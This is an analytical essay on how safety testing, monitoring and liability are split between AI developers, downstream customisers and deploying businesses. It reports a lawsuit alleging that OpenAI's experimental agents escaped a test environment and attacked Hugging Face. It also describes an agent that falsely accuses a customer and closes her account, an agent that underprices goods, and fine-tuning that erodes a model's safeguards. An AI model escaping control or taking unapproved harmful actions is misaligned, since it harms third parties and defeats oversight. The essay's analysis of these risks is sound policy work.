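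A regulator would have far fewer companies to supervise this way. But the original developer cannot predict every modification, and it may ban harmless ones to protect itself. It also loses most of its control over modifications once it publishes the model's weights.

Liability law covers harms that nobody thought to regulate, but it generally applies after someone has been hurt. Voluntary guidance is quick to issue, but careless companies can ignore it.

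Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance now and placing some duties on original developers to limit the risks of modification. They would regulate downstream developers directly only where those developers could still raise risks to an unacceptable level. That order makes sense for models that run on the original developer's own servers. Governments may need to regulate downstream developers sooner when a model's weights are published, because the original developer then has the least control.

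### Testing the model twice

Hacker and Holweg see a model's output as the joint product of its original developer and the company that customises it, so they want both to test the model. The original developer would use standard benchmarks in a general setting, and the customiser would test the adapted model under the conditions of its intended use. This resembles the split between laboratory and field tests for face recognition.

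They would also keep a copy of the original model, so that investigators could test it with the same request after something goes wrong. If a customised legal assistant falsely accuses a professor of a crime and the original model does not, the fault probably lies in the customisation. The original developer would generally not be responsible for problems that arise only from the customer's use, unless, for example, it had failed to warn of known limitations.

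Comparing the models takes many attempts because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. If the original model makes the false accusation 1% of the time, an investigator would need about 300 attempts to be 95% sure of seeing it at least once. The lab must also keep old models available for years after it stops selling them.

Comparing a model's test results before and after customisation can blame the wrong party, even if the tests are repeated. Suppose the original model refuses every dangerous request but loses its safeguards after harmless fine-tuning on customer emails. The comparison would make the customiser appear responsible, although the developer's safeguards were too fragile for ordinary use. The developer should therefore also test the model after a few typical modifications.

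Hacker and Holweg would decide when a company that customises a model becomes a provider by combining a compute threshold with a review of whether the change creates or increases risks. This test would catch small, dangerous modifications that the Commission's compute threshold misses, but two companies could in good faith reach different conclusions about the same change. Hacker and Holweg would also simplify compliance for smaller companies without reducing their liability.

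They also want anyone who becomes a new provider under the AI Act to count as a new manufacturer under the EU's product liability rules, and vice versa. The current tests differ, so a company that retrained a diagnostic model for a different disease could become its manufacturer while using far less than a third of the original compute. It would then be liable for injuries without having had a model provider's duty to document the change.

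### What the labs' contracts leave to customers

Companies that sell access to models also divide safety duties by contract, partly through usage policies. These policies change often, so a business should check the version in force when it signs.

Anthropic's September 2025 policy set conditions for consumer-facing uses in fields such as law, health care, insurance, employment and housing. A qualified professional had to review advice or decisions before they reached anyone, and the business had to disclose that it used AI. OpenAI's October 2025 policy barred customers from automating high-stakes decisions in similar fields without human review. It also banned face recognition databases built without people's consent. Google's December 2024 policy required human supervision of automated decisions that could seriously harm people's rights.

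The labs left most testing of particular uses to the customer. Anthropic's commercial terms made customers responsible for judging whether the model's output suited their purpose and whether a person should check it. OpenAI and Anthropic both advise businesses, in published guidance, to build tests from their own tasks, with realistic examples and a clear standard for a good answer. This is sensible because an insurer, for example, knows what a correct claims decision looks like and a lab usually does not. But the usage policies set no maximum error rate or minimum number of test cases, so an insurer could comply after testing the model on only ten claims.

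Labs can enforce some of these rules better than a face recognition vendor can. A lab that runs the model on its own servers can detect requests for malware and suspend the customer, but it cannot see whether a recruiter read an application before accepting the model's recommendation. To enforce its rule on human review, the lab would have to ask customers for records or audit them.

Banning high-risk uses in its terms may not exempt a lab from the duties of a high-risk provider. Under draft European Commission guidelines from May 2026, which Gardhouse and colleagues describe, a general-purpose system can count as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses consistently in its instructions, contracts and other materials. A lab could therefore still owe those duties if its terms banned automated hiring but its instructions showed customers how to rank applicants.

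## Do the lessons of facial recognition carry over to general-purpose models?

Safety work for general-purpose models can be divided much as it is for face recognition, but every task becomes harder. A face recognition system does one thing, so a vendor can measure how often it fails and a guard can see what an alert means. A language model may answer questions, write code or issue refunds, and a company that builds a product on it can change how it behaves. That company, the downstream developer, takes on work that the vendor or the shop would do in a simple face recognition purchase.

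### Testing without a single error rate

Wang and colleagues name three properties that make a task-specific system easier to test: it has an obvious target because developers trained it for one task, testers can define the range of inputs, and other testers can repeat the measurement. NIST's face recognition tests have all three. Developers don't train a general-purpose model only to handle refunds, so testers measure broad abilities instead, often with multiple-choice questions that don't much resemble a customer's complaint.

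A shop can recover much of what is missing by testing the finished product on one job. If its customer-service agent made no mistakes about refunds in 3,000 independent, realistic test conversations, then by the same rule that applies to false alerts, the true error rate would probably be below 0.1%. But the result would apply only to similar conversations and to that version of the model, its instructions and its tools. Experiments on language models suggest that changing any of these can matter.

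### Does a safety result survive fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the new training data is harmless. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open models on two sets of 14,624 ordinary instructions and answers. They repeated each run five times with different random seeds, which control the chance elements of training, and then gave the models 440 unsafe requests. In all four combinations of model and dataset, the fine-tuned models complied substantially more often than the originals.

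Chance also made a surprising difference. In the most extreme case, the same model with the same training data complied with 73% of the requests or 82%, depending on the random seed, a difference of about 40 requests between two products that their maker would consider identical. The new content seems to have caused most of the weakening, because fine-tuning one of the models on its own answers weakened it much less.

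Later work by some of the same researchers found more mixed results. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on five datasets, including school maths and science questions, and tried four settings for each. They then asked the models 1,840 unsafe questions. Only the smallest model became more harmful on average. The two largest stayed about the same, and the fourth became safer.

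They also found that the AI model they used as an automated judge was unreliable. Models that had learned to answer science questions with a single letter sometimes answered dangerous questions the same way, and the judge labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. A company could therefore reject a harmless product because of the judge's errors. Both studies used mainly small open models, so the effect may be larger or smaller in the leading commercial ones.

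Fine-tuning may also change behaviour that the customer doesn't test. In one experiment in *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026), fine-tuning on medical questions raised medical scores but lowered truthfulness test scores under every standard method of choosing the training data. The researchers' own method reduced the side effects but sacrificed some medical accuracy. In another experiment, fine-tuning improved the unrelated behaviour. A company that tested only its product's medical knowledge would have missed both changes.

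Whether a company can repair the damage depends on what it can access. *SafeTune* (2026) compares repairs ranging from a patch that takes less than a minute to retraining that takes hours, and some of them require the model's weights or its original training data. A company that fine-tunes a model on the developer's servers may have neither, so it can find the problem but may need the developer to fix it.

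### New instructions, documents and tools

Many businesses write a system prompt instead of fine-tuning a model. The prompt is a standing set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. According to *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), it sets the assistant's identity, its tools, and when the assistant should refuse requests or pass them to a person.

Even instructions about tone can affect safety. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), a prompt for a sarcastic persona raised harm scores for DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT models by 1.9 to 2.8 points over the first 33 turns of a conversation. Few shops would want a sarcastic assistant, but *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found more broadly that, early in a conversation, models with an assigned persona were more likely both to follow harmful requests and to refuse harmless ones. A test that counted only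 one of these errors could make the product look safer than it was.

A business can also connect the model to its own documents, so that it looks up relevant passages before answering. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025) found that many of a model's unsafe answers remained and new ones appeared. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) cites earlier research in which 94.7% of the retrieved documents were safe, so unsafe documents are not the main explanation for the increase in unsafe answers. A business therefore can't make its assistant safe just by checking its own files, but it can start with a safer model, since the models mostly kept their safety ranking when connected to documents.

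In the largest of these experiments, *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six leading models directly and in three scaffolds, with 60,112 scored evaluations. A scaffold is software that lets a model work in several steps, use tools or pass parts of a job to other copies of itself. The questions covered bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

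Two scaffolds lowered the average safety score by 0.8 percentage points, a difference Gringras had decided in advance to treat as negligible. The third, which splits a question into parts for separate copies of the model, lowered it by 7.3 points, or about one extra failure in 14 answers. Some of this drop may come from the test, because the scaffold often removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions before passing them on. Asking the same questions with and without options changed scores by about 5 to 20 points on most of the benchmarks.

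The averages also hid large differences between models. In the third scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points worse on sycophancy and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points better. This is a harder problem than the gap between laboratory and street performance in face recognition. A badly placed camera usually makes any face recognition software worse, so a vendor can warn its customers about it. A model developer cannot give a similar warning about a scaffold that makes one model safer and another less safe. Gringras concludes that somebody has to test each configuration, and usually only the company that assembles the product can.

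### What can a developer see?

When a business uses a model through an online service, every request goes to the developer's servers, along with the system prompt and any documents the model needs. The developer may therefore see more than a face recognition vendor whose software runs inside a shop. But it sees only the text, so if an agent tells a customer that her parcel has arrived, the developer cannot tell whether it has.

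Developers can look for patterns without reading every conversation. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* describes how Anthropic gave three outside research groups summary findings from conversations in April and May 2026. Anthropic says some of the results revealed violations of its usage rules. But the conversations came from its own chat service and from consumers who had agreed to share their use of its coding tool, so the project doesn't show how much Anthropic could learn about a business customer's product.

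Privacy rules can prevent a developer from seeing evidence it needs. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes Anthropic's account of three bugs that had made Claude's answers worse. The company's tests had missed the problem, and its privacy controls kept engineers from examining faulty conversations unless users had reported them as feedback. A business contract can go further and require the developer to delete requests soon after answering them. This protects the business's customers, but the business must then keep its own records and send the developer examples when something goes wrong.

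Users may also notice a fault first. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Anthropic had traced complaints about its coding tool, Claude Code, to three separate changes. According to InfoQ (2026), the company had not caught any of them through internal tests or its employees' own use of the tool. These changes made the tool less useful rather than dangerous, but the company could also miss a change that weakened the tool's safeguards.

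If a business downloads a model's weights and runs the model on its own computers, the developer does not receive the requests and cannot monitor them. The developer also cannot force anyone to install a corrected version. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counted about 2,700 derivatives of four small open models, and warns that organisations may reuse such models without repeating the original safety training. When a product runs on downloaded weights, whoever runs the product has to do the monitoring.

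### What is the equivalent of a false positive?

A face recognition alert contains one claim, which staff can mark as right or wrong. But a general-purpose model can make several kinds of mistake, and different people notice different kinds.

| Mistake | Who is likely to notice | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, such as a refund rule that doesn't exist | The customer, but often only after relying on it | The shop corrects the answer and makes good any loss |
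| Wrongful refusal, such as declining to explain how to store bleach safely | The customer, who may leave without complaining | An employee answers, and the software company or developer adjusts the product |
| Wrong action, such as closing an account | The customer or the shop | The shop reverses the action, if it still can |

The person who notices an AI agent's mistake may have no reason to report it. Gardhouse and colleagues recount that in Anthropic's first vending machine trial, Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave employees steep discounts when they asked. The customers who knew about the low prices benefited from them. A shop should therefore check its agent's actions against its accounts instead of waiting for complaints.

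Wrongful refusals are the easiest to overlook because nothing visible happens. The developer can measure them with harmless test questions, but only the business knows which questions its customers need answered.

### A false accusation of theft

Suppose a shop uses a customer-service agent that a software company built on a developer's language model. The agent handles 2,000 conversations a day, reads delivery and refund records, and can close accounts. A customer writes that her parcel never arrived. The agent replies that she received it and is trying to steal from the shop, then closes her account.

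Any of the three companies could have contributed:

| Possible cause | Who can correct it |
|---|---|
| The shop's record wrongly listed the parcel as delivered | Shop |
| The shop let the agent close accounts without approval | Shop |
| The system prompt told the agent to treat a second refund request as fraud | Software company |
| The software company fine-tuned the model on fraud investigators' emails, and it learned to accuse people | Software company |
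| An update made the model more likely to state suspicions as facts | Developer |

The software company can investigate by changing one thing at a time and replaying each version of the conversation many times. These invented results show what it might find:

| Version | Accusations in 200 replays |
|---|---|
| As it happened | 60 |
| With the correct delivery record | 2 |
| Without the fraud instruction | 10 |
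| With the model from before the update | 56 |

The update made little or no difference. Correcting the wrong record would have prevented 97% of the accusations, and deleting the harsh instruction would have prevented 83%. Those figures add up to 180%, so a court could not treat them as shares of the fault. The test also doesn't clear the developer completely, because a better model might have asked for proof of delivery despite the record and the instruction. The software company could check this by replaying the conversation with a competitor's model.

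The shop should deal with the customer, as it should after a false face recognition match, by withdrawing the accusation, reopening her account and correcting the record. The software company should remove the instruction for every shop that uses the product and look for other people the agent has accused. If the replays had pointed to the update, the software company should have told the developer.

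Finding such mistakes is harder than correcting them. If the agent wrongly accuses someone in 0.1% of conversations, it does so twice a day. A manager who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations a day will find one about every 20 days. A better approach would be for the software to hold every message that alleges theft, and every attempt to close an account, until an employee approves it. Much like a face recognition alert, each hold would be a specific event that staff can check and count. The software may miss an accusation phrased in unusual words, so the manager should still read a sample of the other conversations.

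### What can staff check?

A guard who receives a facial recognition alert has two faces to compare, and a blurred picture at least looks unreliable. Errors in an agent's message can be harder to spot because a false sentence can read as smoothly as a true one. An employee may have to review a fluent paragraph that contains a correct order number, an outdated refund rule and an accusation with no evidence behind it.

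Staff should learn to check the underlying records, such as the courier's photograph, the written refund policy and the customer's earlier orders, rather than rely on the model's explanation of its answer. Reed and colleagues point out that the model will give a plausible explanation that need not match how it reached that answer. The software company can help by displaying the records beside the message.

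Reed and colleagues also warn that employees may start approving a system's suggestions automatically. They expect the business to prevent this through training and better procedures. Workload matters too, because checking all 2,000 conversations at three minutes each would take 100 hours a day, and staff would almost certainly skim. If only 40 conversations involved accusations, closed accounts or large refunds, checking those would take two hours.

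The shop could also occasionally send its staff a practice message containing a false accusation, like a practice alert in face recognition, to see whether they stop it. The error rates from the face-matching experiments don't apply directly, since checking a delivery record is a different skill.

### Air Canada answered for its chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered a deployer to pay for its chatbot's wrong answer. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and the chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt that travellers could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after the trip. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied in time, but the airline refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel.

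Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. The chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason customers should have to check one part of a website against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

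The reasoning fits the theft example well. The shop put the agent in front of its customers, so it should be responsible for what the agent tells them. But the tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligence, so a company that had tested its chatbot carefully would have a better defence.

The case does not help to divide the cost between a business and its suppliers. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, so the chatbot may not have been a language model, and no supplier took part. The decision also came from a small claims tribunal and does not bind other courts.

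### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

OpenAI both built the models and ran the agents involved in the events behind California's November 2026 lawsuit against the company, so there was no separate deployer. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days.

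The state alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It says the company deliberately tests models without some of the safeguards its public models have. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs of escape and, by its own account, learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports a further allegation that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27. No court has ruled on these allegations.

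OpenAI responded that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It also said it had strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports since the attack. Its point about other labs could help it argue that its precautions were normal for the industry. But it could also help the state, because it is hard to call a problem unforeseeable when every lab knows about it.

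California relies on its laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. It wants a court to order changes to the defendants' practices, restitution and the surrender of profits, and to impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. The court might count violations differently, but the orders to change practices could matter more than the fines.

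OpenAI had to do all four tasks in this case, from testing its safeguards to training the people who watched the agents. A law that gave monitoring duties only to customers would not have covered this case. A company's duties should therefore depend on what it does, so that a developer running its own agents also has a deployer's duties. These duties should start before the developer sells or releases the model, since OpenAI's model was still experimental when the agents attacked Hugging Face.

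### Should developers or deployers carry more?

The best argument for giving developers more of the work is that one flaw can reach every customer. If 5,000 businesses each spent £200 working around the same fault, they would spend £1 million on a problem the developer might fix once. Many would never find it. Williams and colleagues add that the original developers generally have the resources to take effective measures. The experiments with retrieved documents support this view, because many of the original model's unsafe answers remained in the finished product.

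On the other hand, most everyday harm depends on how a business uses the model. The same model can write a children's story or close a customer's account. Wang and colleagues argue that rules for the model alone tend to be broad but shallow, because they leave out the details that make a particular use dangerous. A developer could test the model thoroughly and still not know that the shop's delivery records are faulty.

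Deployers also have less excuse than they used to for being surprised by what an agent does. Blycha and colleagues argue that published incidents have made it foreseeable that an agent may exceed its instructions, even if nobody can predict exactly how. If so, a shop that lets an agent close accounts without approval could not defend itself by calling the agent unpredictable.

The argument for giving safety duties to developers is strongest when a model is dangerous in almost anyone's hands, for example because it can carry out cyberattacks. Deployers are the strongest candidates for these duties when the harm comes from a local record, policy or permission. Reed and colleagues would keep the business that uses the system primarily responsible in regulated fields such as finance, while holding its suppliers to account for the risks they create. In the theft example, those suppliers would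 include the software company, which wrote the harsh instruction and could remove it for every shop at once.
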